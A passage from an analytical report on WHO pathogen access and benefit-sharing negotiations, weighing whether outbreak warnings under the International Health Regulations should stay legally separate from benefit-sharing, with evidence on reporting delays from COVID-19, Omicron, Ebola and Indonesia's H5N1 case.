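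Under the draft, a country notifies WHO after it has shared a sample, whereas in the September account the notice is the second step and comes before any sharing. A country that refused to share would therefore have nothing to notify under the draft. The draft also uses "shall" throughout, so by September governments had either moved away from binding language or never accepted it. They probably never accepted it, because the Bureau wrote the draft as a proposal and the African region rejected the latest text when the sixth round opened, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tense start to final pandemic agreement talks*.

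WHO's public summary of the September round, *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026), reports progress in general terms and does not mention the four steps. The steps are well supported as a description of what governments were discussing, but the evidence for how far they had converged comes from Third World Network's account. The other details of the notice, including the deadline, also come from that account.

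According to Ramakrishnan, many countries, mainly developed ones, want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen and then share materials and sequences on request. The European Union is concerned that a country might identify a dangerous pathogen and keep quiet because it poses no active risk. Other countries object that scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote reservoirs (places or animal populations where a pathogen persists), where they pose no immediate risk to people. These countries want to assess the risk first and notify WHO only if the assessment calls for it.

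The proposed 24 hours would start at a different point from the IHR's, which run from the end of the assessment, so the annex could set an earlier deadline for reporting a human outbreak. The IHR probably don't require notification of a virus that scientists find in bats in an uninhabited forest. The virus may be unusual, but it has caused no illness, and nothing suggests that it is about to spread or lead to travel restrictions. The annex would create a new duty to report such a virus, and a government might reasonably hesitate to do so when nobody has been infected and the news could frighten tourists.

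The objection is much weaker once a person is infected. It also doesn't justify leaving the assessment without a time limit, as the March draft does. A government that wanted better contract terms could keep its assessment open while it negotiated. The annex could instead set a short deadline for any pathogen that has infected people and a longer one for a pathogen found only in animals. The countries with remote reservoirs would lose little, and the EU would get early notice of the cases that matter most.

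Governments also disagree about which pathogens count. The September text combines a list with criteria for new or previously unknown pathogens, but negotiators had not yet discussed the provisions that would set out the list or the criteria. Most developed countries want an open-ended definition, while many developing countries want a closed one so that they know what they must share and what they would receive in return. These developing countries also ask why a country should share a pathogen that can cause a PHEIC if the benefits start only in a pandemic emergency. An official with an unexplained cluster of cases may be unable to apply any such definition because nobody has identified the pathogen yet. The official could answer the IHR's four questions without a diagnosis, so a warning that depended on the annex's definition could come later than one under the IHR.

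### Three ways to draft the clause

Suppose a health ministry finds five patients with severe pneumonia, and its laboratory identifies a new coronavirus. The ministry believes that manufacturers are evading their contracts and has decided to stop cooperating with the PABS system until they pay. Its remaining obligations to WHO depend partly on how the negotiators draft the annex.

The first option is to refer to the IHR and leave the duty to report as it is. The annex would provide that nothing in it changes a state's duties under Articles 6 to 10 of the IHR, and that a dispute about benefits does not suspend or delay them. The ministry would have to notify WHO within the usual time and keep sending case counts and laboratory results, including the identity of the virus. It could still withhold samples if the annex allowed that. The clause would not settle whether the IHR already require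 states to share the sequence, so the negotiators would have to add a sentence on that or leave the question open.

Developing countries should find this option acceptable, because it would take away nothing they have formally claimed. When the African Group proposed in 2022 to exempt sequences from the IHR, it did not propose changing the 24-hour notification. The main drawback is that the IHR may not cover a virus found only in animals, so the EU might not get the early notice it wants of such viruses.

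The second option, which would link reporting to benefits most closely, is to create a separate notice inside the annex that is conditional on the annex's benefits. The ministry would still owe its IHR notification, because one treaty's conditions do not suspend a duty under another. But it could refuse the annex notice, and it might report only five pneumonia cases to WHO under the IHR, withholding the name of the virus as a matter for the annex. That would breach Article 6.2 of the IHR, but a government could defend the omission long enough to delay other countries' tests.

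The ministry would need wording in the annex that let it refuse. Under general treaty law, a state may sometimes suspend its duties in response to another party's serious breach, but a vaccine company is not a party to the treaty. One possible basis is a clause in the IGWG Bureau's draft that requires all elements of the PABS system to start operating at the same time. Bangladesh asked for this at the May Assembly, so that no country would have to share pathogens before the contracts and the tracing system were working. The clause covers the start of the system and is hard to read as permission to stop later. But until the system starts, a state would not owe a notice that only the annex requires.

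The negotiators could require in the annex a separate notice of dangerous animal viruses, and state that the duty to give it applies despite any dispute about benefits. That would deal with the EU's concern without giving the ministry a reason to delay the notice.

The third option is to omit any mention of the IHR. The IHR would continue to apply, so on the better reading the ministry would owe the same warning as under the first option. The Assembly's resolution also calls for "coherence and complementarity" between the two treaties. But the March draft contains its own duty to provide "accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information", in almost the same words as Article 6.2 of the IHR. A government could argue that the annex, as the later and more specific treaty, governs that information and that the information is part of access.

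This argument is weak, because a later treaty displaces an earlier one between the same states only where the two are incompatible, and a state can easily comply with two duties to send the same information. A court would probably reject the argument, but no court is likely to hear the case during an outbreak, and the ministry only needs the argument to seem plausible for a week.

The table shows what the ministry would owe under each option while it disputes the benefits. The column on animal viruses assumes that nobody is ill.

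| Drafting option | First warning of the five cases | Case counts and laboratory findings | A virus found only in animals | Samples and sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to the IHR and leave them untouched | Owed under the IHR | Owed, and the annex confirms it | Owed only if it meets the IHR's own test | Depends on the annex; the IHR may already require the sequence |
| Create a second notice that depends on the annex | Owed under the IHR, though the ministry may withhold the annex notice | Owed under the IHR, but the ministry can claim that the annex governs them | Annex notice not owed during the dispute | The ministry may withhold them if the annex makes sharing conditional too |
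| Say nothing about the IHR | Owed under the IHR | Owed on the better reading, but open to argument | Owed only if it meets the IHR's own test | Depends on the annex; the IHR may already require the sequence |

The IGWG Bureau's draft is closest to the third option. It requires states to comply with applicable international law, which includes the IHR, but it mentions the IHR by name only in connection with access to health products. The negotiators could move it to the first option with one or two sentences. They could also delete the draft's own duty to provide public health information, or limit it to the details that accompany a sample, such as the place and time of collection.

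### Who holds the sequence, and who may see it anonymously

At the seventh round of talks in July 2026, the African countries united behind what they call a federated model, while the European Union and its developed-country allies backed a "hybrid" one, according to *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026).

In the federated model, countries or regions keep their own materials and data. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic talks: what are the two models for sharing pathogens?* describes how a request would work. A user registers once with a central catalogue and receives a single credential. The catalogue sends each request to the country or regional centre that holds the material. If that centre has its own terms, the user must accept them before receiving any results. A manufacturer must also accept a data access agreement with the centre and sign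 a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

The single registration would save time because users would not have to prove their identity to each country separately, but the local terms could cancel that saving. If ten countries each attach their own conditions to sequences of the same virus, a laboratory comparing them would have to accept ten sets of terms. Foreign governments count as users too, so the delay could affect public health laboratories as well as drug companies. The model covers materials and data, so governments could adopt it and still keep case reports outside the bargain. The annex would have to make clear that findings drawn from a sequence are part of the report, even when the sequence itself stays in the country.

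Pakistan told the May Assembly that the hybrid model, with its "parallel open and closed access pathways", would protect the commercial privileges of a few manufacturers. A company that can download a sequence through the open pathway without identifying itself has little reason to sign a contract to use the closed one.

Registration is therefore one of the most contested points. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported after the July round that developed countries wanted anonymous access to sequences, and that this would make benefit-sharing "impossible to operationalise" effectively. Bangladesh considers registration a precondition for tracing, and Pakistan called anonymous access a pathway to biopiracy. According to *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes*, opponents see registration as a barrier to research and to exchange between databases.

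Many delegations were open to a click-wrap agreement, in which a user accepts terms on a web page before downloading a sequence. They disagreed about whether those terms should include a commitment to share benefits or only basic conditions of use. Accepting terms with a click delays access much less than having lawyers negotiate a contract. One possible compromise, which the negotiators raised as a question, is to require more of commercial users than of others. Hospitals and public laboratories would still have quick access, but a company could call itself non-commercial and later sell a product. A persistent identifier that stayed attached to the sequence might help to expose this, though nothing in a finished vaccine shows which database its designer used.

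Databases have also tried delaying open access. The sequence database Pathoplexus told the July round that it had released one set of data "to fully open status" after its publication in a journal, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume*. The delay may reassure scientists who fear that others will publish first, but Pathoplexus acknowledged that it does not settle how to share benefits from commercial use.

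Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, would avoid the problem by not tying benefits to access. KEI's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes that the obligations begin when a company registers and sells a product, and that governments enforce them. Companies cannot sell a vaccine anonymously, so nobody would need to know who had downloaded the sequence. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) makes the same case for KEI, arguing that trading access for equity "has known flaws".

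KEI's plan fits legal separation well, because a country would gain nothing by withholding a virus or a warning. But governments of countries with large drug companies would have to impose duties on those companies, and several of them prefer voluntary commitments. A developing country that gave up control over its samples would have to trust those governments to impose the duties.

### American health aid and specimens

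While these talks continued, the United States was negotiating separately with African governments. It says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. Leaving gives it an obvious reason to seek pathogens through its own agreements.

In November 2025, Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reported that African governments were under pressure to accept memorandums of understanding that would trade pathogen information for health aid. Zimbabwe, speaking for WHO's African members and four other states, said that pathogen materials and sequences should flow "exclusively" through the PABS system. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) advised African countries to reject the specimen and data terms, arguing that these undermined their sovereignty. PEPFAR is the American programme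 that pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad, so a government deciding whether to refuse might have to consider the effect on patients whose drugs it funds.

Under these agreements, the funder can withhold aid until it receives a virus, which is the reverse of a country withholding a virus until it receives vaccines. If an agreement also covered outbreak reports, governments might well report to Washington faster, since a late report could put their health funding at risk. The strength of that pressure depends on the text each government signs, particularly on whether it makes payment conditional on each report or only lists reporting among both sides' promises.

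Governments would still have to notify WHO, but a small ministry with one office for urgent reports might notify the funder first. Neighbouring countries would then depend on Washington to pass on the warning. If the aid ended over an unrelated dispute, the reports to Washington might also stop, while the duty under the IHR would remain.

The bilateral agreements could also weaken the benefits the annex is meant to secure. Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* reports that South Africa was the first country to share the sequence of the Omicron variant, while the continent struggled to get COVID-19 vaccines. African negotiators hope to prevent a repeat by requiring companies to sign a contract with WHO in return for access to pathogens. An American company that could get the same virus through a bilateral agreement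 would have less reason to sign. It still could, because the contracts are with companies and don't require their governments to join the Pandemic Agreement. But a government that had promised its specimens to Washington and then agreed to share them only through WHO would have to break one of those promises when the next virus appeared.

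## Why outbreak warnings come late

No government may legally hold back an outbreak report until it receives vaccines or money, and the unfinished PABS annex has not changed that. Warnings still come late, often by weeks. Most of the measured delay comes before anyone has recognised the outbreak, so officials have nothing to report. The rest comes after somebody knows about the outbreak and may have reasons to wait.

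### How long it takes to notice and report

The longest series of measurements covers 347 outbreaks that WHO reported in its public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) dated the start of each outbreak by the first known symptoms or medical visit, then looked for the earliest sign of its discovery. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to public disclosure, and 49 days to WHO's own report.

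The last figure exaggerates how late WHO was informed. According to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024), WHO generally tells governments through a closed website before it publishes a bulletin, and checking the details with the people handling the outbreak can delay publication. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only outbreaks that WHO eventually wrote about and misses any that a government managed to hide.

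Delays varied widely by region. In Africa, the median was 27 days to discovery and 43 days to public communication. In WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, the medians were 5 and 19 days.

Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised IHR became binding. They report an "84% reduction in discovery delay", but their figure is a hazard ratio of 1.84, which means that an undiscovered outbreak was 84 per cent more likely to be discovered on any given day after the change. If that chance were constant from day to day, the average delay would fall by about 46 per cent. The IHR may not have caused the improvement, because when the researchers tried other years as the dividing line, the improvement was greatest for 2005, two years before the rules took effect.

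They found no significant change after 2007 in the time until an outbreak became public. This counts against the idea that a binding duty produces faster warnings. But the IHR require a government to tell WHO, not the public, so confidential reports may have become faster without affecting this measure. Nuzzo and Shearer's *International Engagement Is Critical to Fighting Epidemics* (2017) credits the IHR with more timely reports to WHO but gives no figures.

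In 2021, public health researchers proposed a newer measure, the 7-1-7 target. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, tell the responsible public health authority within one day of detecting it, and complete seven early response actions, such as starting an investigation, within another seven days. The middle step is usually called notification, but it means telling an authority inside the country, so the target doesn't measure how quickly WHO is told.

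In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and only 11 met all three parts (detection, notification and response). In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) did the same for 1,435 events in Thailand, and half met all three. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers Liberia, and *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* gives an older comparison from countries with weak governments.

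| Setting | Events | Median time from start to detection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 1996–2014 | 347 | 20 days | Public after a median of 32 days from the start |
| Fragile states, 2000–2010 | 16 with known dates | 29 days | Official declaration a median of 30 days after detection |
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 6 days (range 0 to 157) | Domestic authority told after a median of 0 days; 71% within one day |
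| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 0 days | Domestic authority told after a median of 0 days; 73% within one day |
| Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | 134 | 6 days (range 0 to 69) | 97 events met the seven-day detection target |

The rows do not form a trend, because the researchers chose their events differently. The five countries picked events that represented their main risks and had usable records, while Thailand included every event that met its national criteria and had the necessary dates. Liberia's figures omit four outbreaks, mainly because laboratory confirmation took so long that officials could not apply the target. Still, once someone has recorded an event, a domestic authority typically learns of it the same day. Countries can therefore usually speed up warnings more by noticing outbreaks sooner than by shortening the deadline for reporting them.

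Thailand offers some evidence that deadlines help with the remaining cases. Thai law requires officials to report 13 especially dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague, within three hours. For these, 95 per cent of events met the one-day target, against 73 per cent overall. The same law allows seven days for 57 other diseases, so an official can miss the international target and still comply. Dangerous diseases also attract more attention than a school outbreak of diarrhoea, which probably explains part of the difference.

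### How WHO first hears of an outbreak

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO staff scan news sites, social media, official websites and messages from partner organisations at all hours, without waiting for governments to report outbreaks. If a report looks serious, they ask the country's authorities to confirm it. In the paper's example, an analyst notices an article about unexplained deaths, WHO's country office confirms the story with the health ministry the next day, and the government then notifies WHO. A record of that outbreak would show a proper notification, even though the first warning came from a journalist.

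Governments were the first source for 34 per cent of 5,013 confirmed events that WHO logged between 2001 and 2020, and the log lists WHO as the first source for the other 66 per cent (WHO 2022). From 2007, when the revised IHR took effect, governments' annual share averaged 43 per cent.

The share of outbreaks that WHO first learned of from unofficial sources is below 66 per cent, though probably still large. In Africa, WHO's country offices pass on messages between the health ministry and the regional office, and the log may count these as coming from WHO. The log lists governments as the first source for 28 per cent of African events, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in Europe and the Americas. WHO warns that changes in the African share over time may reflect how staff recorded events more than how governments behaved.

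The replies to WHO's questions are a better test of willingness, because by then the government knows that WHO has heard something. Article 10 of the IHR allows 24 hours for a first reply. In 2020, WHO sent verification requests about 42 events in the Americas and received 26 replies in time. Eight more came within 48 hours, four came later and four never came. This was the region's best result on record. In Europe, 15 of 17 replies arrived within 24 hours. The combined figure for the two regions was 41 of 59, or about 69 per cent, in a year when COVID-19 had made health ministries unusually attentive.

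Delays continued after the pandemic. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) states that delays in both notification and verification "continued to be observed in 2023", but gives no numbers and names no countries. At the World Health Assembly of May 2026, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO to say more about the requests that governments had not answered within 24 hours, and why. WHO could easily do this because it already holds the dates. Publishing them by country would put some pressure on governments, which no treaty article now does.

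A government may reply late because it is still checking what happened, not because it is hiding something. Saad Duque, Greene-Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture*, call verification one of the steps that limit WHO's speed, and mention remote and conflict-affected areas as reasons. A ministry may have to send someone on a journey of several days by road before it knows the answer.

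### Weak surveillance

Weak surveillance is the best-documented cause of delay. Bochner and colleagues asked officials in the five countries what had caused delays in each event. The officials listed 41 obstacles to detection. The most common, with 12 mentions, was that health workers did not suspect the disease or know what to look for. Slow laboratory confirmation was second. Most of the obstacles arose in clinics and communities rather than in the ministry that must report to WHO.

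Officials listed 32 obstacles to passing on news of an outbreak, and 14 of them arose in municipal, district and provincial offices, more than anywhere else. The 32 included seven simple failures to report, four problems with electronic systems or network coverage, and three staff shortages. In Thailand the main obstacles included patients who sought care late and weak coordination between agencies. A legal duty on the national government does little to make patients seek care sooner.

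The IHR gave countries until 2012 to build basic surveillance, subject to extensions. By 2014 only a third of governments said they had done so, according to Nuzzo and Shearer. Even a country that notices an outbreak may be unable to identify it. Liberia had no reagents for some mpox tests and had to send suspected yellow fever samples abroad for confirmation. The ministry in such a country can report an unexplained illness at once but must ship a sample to identify it, so the warning and the sample are hard to separate in practice.

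These studies are less informative about motives, because government officials supplied the list of obstacles, and an official is more likely to cite a lack of staff than to write that a minister wanted to delay reporting. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* notes that earlier research looked largely at countries' ability to detect and report outbreaks. So the evidence for weak surveillance is strong partly because researchers have looked for it more often.

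### Fear of trade and travel restrictions

A government that reports an outbreak can lose flights, tourists and export orders within days, and the IHR offer it no compensation. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop has argued that governments delay reports because they expect trade and travel barriers. This incentive is plausible, but its effect is hard to measure. Most outbreaks never lead to barriers, and researchers can measure a delay only if the outbreak later comes to light.

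The harm from restrictions is easier to document than their effect on reporting. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, airlines cancelled flights to the affected countries, and medical staff and protective equipment arrived late. Nuzzo and Shearer think these delays probably caused more deaths and further spread. American politicians demanded a travel ban after a single imported case, against the advice of WHO and the country's own disease control agency. Article 43 of the IHR restrains governments but not companies, and the airlines acted voluntarily, so much of the problem would have remained even if every government had complied fully.

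South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus is the example governments cite most. Laboratories found the variant in a specimen collected on 9 November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. WHO named it a variant of concern two days later. By then the United Kingdom had announced it would halt flights from several southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States followed within days. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for finding the variant quickly.

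A warning about a new variant, unlike one about a new disease, depends on a genetic sequence, because patients' symptoms may look the same as before. South Africa shared both the warning and the sequence within about two weeks of collecting the first specimen, without asking for anything first. Other countries still imposed travel restrictions. This is good evidence that prompt reporting can hurt the country that reports, and a health minister elsewhere could reasonably take that into account, but it doesn't show that South Africa or any other country reported more slowly the next time.

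Delays in tourist areas can have causes other than concealment. Hotel outbreaks made up about 3 per cent of the Thai total, and none met the full 7-1-7 target. Hotel owners have an obvious reason to keep quiet, but guests also fall ill after checking out and may see a doctor in another province or country, which makes a cluster hard to spot even if everyone is honest.

### Domestic politics

Officials may also delay reports for domestic reasons. A local official may fear blame from superiors, or a government may not want bad news before an election or a festival. Field epidemiologists questioned for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* named political and bureaucratic barriers below the national level, and shortages of staff and laboratories. They also thought that political support and a culture of reporting made it easier to report outbreaks.

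Kluberg and colleagues sorted the 347 outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was at the time, which allows a rough comparison. In the most democratic group, the median outbreak was discovered after 17 days and became public after 23. In the least democratic group, the median outbreak was discovered after 10 days and became public after 32.5. The least democratic governments apparently learned of outbreaks sooner but released the news later.

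That pattern is what we would expect if politics caused delay, but it is weak evidence. The researchers saw no noteworthy trend across the four groups, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. The two medians come from slightly different sets of outbreaks, so the difference between them is approximate. The groups probably also differ in their mix of diseases and regions.

### COVID-19: the warning and the genome

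China was slow both to warn of COVID-19 and to release the virus's genetic sequence, and the two delays had separate timetables. WHO dates the first report it received to 31 December 2019, and that report came from public sources rather than a notification from Beijing. WHO's office in China found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO's scanning system picked up a post on ProMED, an email network for disease reports.

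| Date | Warning | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 December 2019 | A doctor in Wuhan reports unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials. | A researcher in Beijing submits a nearly complete genome to the American database GenBank. It stays unpublished because the submission is incomplete. |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals in an internal notice, which leaks. | – |
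| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases, and WHO learns of them. | – |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports. | – |
| 3 January | China gives WHO details of 44 cases. | National officials restrict what laboratories may publish about the virus. |
| 5 January | WHO issues its first public bulletin. | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai completes a genome and submits it to GenBank. |
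| 11 January | – | Zhang's colleague Edward Holmes posts that genome online. |
| 12 January | – | China shares sequences officially. |
| 20 January | China confirms publicly that the virus spreads between people. | – |
| 30 January | WHO's Director-General declares a PHEIC. | – |

The cluster of cases in Wuhan became public 11 days before the virus's genome did. Other countries could act on news of the cluster alone, as Taiwan did when it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. But a reliable test for the virus required the genome, and at least one laboratory had nearly all of it two weeks before it became public.

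China asked for no vaccines or payment in return for sharing, so a quarrel over benefits can't explain the delay. The restrictions on laboratories point to political control over information. Doctors also needed time to see that these patients were unusual, because pneumonia is common in winter. China took about two days to answer the WHO request of 1 January, twice as long as Article 10 allows. But the most damaging delay was probably the wait until 20 January for officials to say clearly that people were infecting each other. Article 6 requires countries to share this kind of public health information, and officials could have done so without sending a sample or a sequence out of China.

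### Ebola in 2026

Ebola had already spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda when WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 17 May 2026, according to APA News' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis* (2026). A PHEIC is WHO's highest alarm short of a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Alert and response* lists 15 confirmed and probable cases in Uganda that came from the Congo. The last confirmed patient there left hospital on 16 July. France also had an imported case, and patients went to Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, some of them for treatment after a diagnosis in the Congo.

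The declaration on 17 May came later than the warning, because a declaration comes after a government has reported, WHO has assessed the event and an emergency committee has met. A late declaration can therefore follow a prompt notification. The spread into Uganda does not prove that the Congo was slow either, since one infected traveller can cross the border before any doctor suspects Ebola.

Here too, the release of the virus's genome has to be timed separately, because we can't tell how quickly it became available from the date of the declaration or the number of exported cases.

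### Indonesia, 2006 to 2008

None of these delays arose from a dispute over benefits, but Indonesia's case did involve one. It comes closest to testing whether a government that withholds samples will also withhold warnings. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 viruses to WHO in late 2006 to gain fairer access to vaccines, though Irwin's *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* dates the break to January 2007.

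Indonesia kept reporting human cases. WHO's table listed 81 confirmed cases for Indonesia on 16 February 2007, 63 of them fatal, according to Fidler (2007), in *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*. Irwin and Hong (2018), in *Viral Sovereignty*, both put the total at 116 by the end of the year. So about 35 more cases became known in ten and a half months, during which WHO's laboratories received very few Indonesian viruses.

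The dispute over samples seemed settled several times in the same period. On the day of that February count, Indonesia agreed in a joint statement with WHO to resume sharing. WHO's David Heymann hoped this would happen within a week or two, but Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, first wanted a new system for access to vaccines. After further talks in March, WHO's network received three samples. By November Indonesia was demanding that every sample it sent abroad be covered by a contract limiting the sample's use to diagnosis unless Indonesia agreed otherwise. In May 2008 it offered to publish sequences through GISAID but still refused to send the viruses.

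Indonesia could withhold viruses from foreign laboratories and still report cases because the ministry could confirm them at home. Hong explains that about 100 designated hospitals took suspected patients and that a reference laboratory in Jakarta tested their samples. A country that relied on a laboratory abroad for confirmation, as Liberia did for yellow fever, would have delayed its own warning by withholding its samples.

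It is less clear how promptly Indonesia reported cases in 2007. A rising case total shows that reports arrived, but not how many days each one took. It also excludes cases that the ministry never confirmed or never disclosed.

Reporting became less open in 2008. In June, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, said that her ministry would stop announcing each bird flu death as it happened and would draw attention to the government's work against the disease. Even without public announcements, the ministry could still have sent WHO confidential notices of each case. But Irwin wrote in 2010 that Indonesia had tended to release its notifications of avian influenza "in batches at certain times of the year". If WHO also received them in batches, Indonesia was breaking the International Health Regulations, which by then were binding and required countries to notify WHO of every human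 case of a new influenza subtype within 24 hours of assessing it.

The change has at least two plausible explanations. Supari, the minister responsible for both policies, may have extended her distrust of WHO from the dispute about samples to the reports. Or she may have been tired of headlines about deaths, and might have done the same even if every Indonesian had been promised a vaccine. Her emphasis on the government's achievements fits the second explanation better, but both could be true.

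Indonesia's case refutes the strongest fear, that a government with a serious grievance over vaccines will necessarily stop reporting. Indonesia had such a grievance and withheld virus samples for years, yet it still reported dozens of cases in 2007. The case can't show that Indonesia kept reporting because the duty to report was legally separate from sample sharing. The IHR became binding only in June 2007, so for the first months of that year Indonesia reported without a treaty duty to do so, although the World Health Assembly had asked states to comply early. Indonesia also had other reasons to report. Journalists and foreign scientists were watching its bird flu outbreak closely, and a hidden cluster would have been embarrassing if discovered. The high case count may even have helped Indonesia's argument, since a country with more deaths than any other had a stronger claim to vaccines.

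Indonesia's case alone also cannot show whether warnings come faster when the duty to report doesn't depend on benefits. That would require comparing Indonesia with a similar government whose duty did depend on them, and no such arrangement existed. H5N1 was not spreading easily between people either, so each report harmed Indonesia less than news of a contagious new disease would have.

In January 2007 Thailand's representative told WHO's Executive Board that his country did not oppose sharing "information and virus", as long as every country had an equal opportunity to get vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. If Indonesia had applied that condition to information as well as viruses, it could also have withheld reports of its 35 new cases in 2007.

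## Arguments for and against keeping the warning separate from the bargain

Thailand's condition in 2007 covered both information and viruses. Supporters of legal separation would let a government set terms for sharing the virus but never for sharing the information. Opponents say this favors countries that already have vaccines, because all the others must hand over something valuable now, while what they get in return depends on later talks.

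### Why a warning is a weak thing to bargain with

A government can warn WHO without first negotiating terms. Samples need terms because the recipient may turn them into a product, but a report that nine people in one district have pneumonia has no such use, and negotiating a contract would only delay it.

Sending the warning also costs a ministry almost nothing, since it takes only an email and a few hours of officials' time. The consequences can be very expensive, as they were for South Africa after it reported Omicron, but a government bears them whether or not it charges for the warning.

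A warning is also hard to keep secret. A ministry that refuses to report an outbreak until it is promised vaccines may find that a journalist reports it first. Journalists can't release virus samples, which is partly why Indonesia could withhold its own for years. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled the decision to report as a game and found that informal sources are less likely than better diagnostic tests to discourage governments from reporting. A better test makes an official report more convincing, so trading partners react to it more harshly, whereas a rumour reaches them whatever the government does. A closed country with few journalists could still hide an outbreak for some time.

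Withholding a warning also hurts neighbouring countries first, because they lose time to respond, and many of them have no vaccines to offer in return. The threat would put some pressure on rich governments, which fear pandemics, but most outbreaks never become pandemics.

### An illustrative example of waiting

In an illustrative example, a state has found an outbreak and expects to lose 100 from travel bans once other countries know. It also hopes for a reward, such as vaccines or money. It expects 20 if it settles now and 50 if it waits a week, because other governments will be more frightened by then. If it delays the warning by that week, it loses 10, because the outbreak grows at home without outside help.

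| Rule | Warn at once | Warn after a week | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state negotiates the reward before it warns | 20 − 100 = −80 | 50 − 10 − 100 = −60 | Wait |
| The reward attaches to the sample | 50 − 100 = −50 | 50 − 10 − 100 = −60 | Warn at once |
| The reward is fixed in advance at 30 | 30 − 100 = −70 | 30 − 10 − 100 = −80 | Warn at once |

Under the first rule, the state gains 30 in reward by waiting and loses only 10, so it waits. If a second week would bring a further gain of more than 10, it would wait again. When the reward attaches to the sample, the state can warn at once and spend the week bargaining. It ends up 10 better off than if it had delayed, and other countries hear of the outbreak a week sooner. A reward fixed in advance is the same on any day, so waiting gains nothing. The table uses 30, but any fixed figure leads to the same choice.

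The second row assumes that the state can control its outbreak without sending the sample anywhere. A state that needs a foreign laboratory to identify the disease may lose part of the 10 while it bargains. If it lost all 10, it would do no better by warning first than by waiting.

Every row of the table includes the loss of 100. If the state would lose less than 50 by hiding the outbreak altogether, hiding it is better for the state than any option in the table. Separating the warning from the bargain removes a reason to delay the report, but the state would still have this reason to hide the outbreak.

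The example also assumes that a ban would cause the same loss this week or next. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009), a summary of the economists' work in *Resources*, suggests that restrictions in proportion to the size of the outbreak at the time of reporting could reward early reports. If a week's delay raised the loss from 100 to 130, the state would warn at once even under the first rule, because warning would leave it at −80 and waiting would leave it at −90. This would require frightened governments to keep their restrictions in proportion, which they didn't do after the Omicron report.

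### What critics of separation are right about

The African Group, Third World Network and the South Centre have argued mainly about samples and sequences, not the 24-hour notification. But if their arguments are sound, they also count against giving warnings without getting anything in return. The strongest version goes roughly as follows.

A uniform duty to report burdens some countries far more than others. A country with few laboratories and few exports has to work harder to find an outbreak, loses more when it reports one, and may wait longest for the vaccine. Its duty is firm and comes with a deadline, while the duties of richer countries are vague. Think Global Health welcomed the Pandemic Agreement but found a "lack of sufficiently concrete obligations", particularly on financing and technology transfer. Even after governments finish the PABS annex, 60 countries must ratify the agreement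 before it takes effect. The duty to report already applies, so poor countries would go on giving warnings for years without the promised benefits.

Control over samples has also been the one source of leverage that worked for these countries. The PIP Framework might never have existed if Indonesia had not refused to share viruses. From this point of view, a rule that excludes anything from the bargaining weakens the side that has least to bargain with. The South Centre told the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that developing countries had shown "remarkable unity" and that the annex must meaningfully advance equity. These countries can press for that only while they hold something others need.

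The reply about leverage is fairly strong. Indonesia got negotiations by withholding its virus samples while it went on reporting cases, and legal separation still lets a country do that. A threat to hide cases would also be hard to believe, because the country's own people are falling ill and it may need outside help to treat them.

The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Supporters can point out that poor countries also have poor neighbours, which may gain most from an early warning. That is a good reason to want every country to report, but not a reason for the country with the outbreak to bear the losses alone. Other countries benefit from the report, so they have some reason to help pay for those losses. The complaint is still a poor argument for delaying warnings.

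### When the sequence is enough to make a vaccine

A more technical objection is that separating the warning from the bargain protects a country's bargaining power only if that power comes from the physical sample. Work on COVID-19 vaccines began with the published genome. If a warning must include the sequence, a country that warns has already given away most of what a vaccine company needs, and its right to bargain over the sample gives it much less power.

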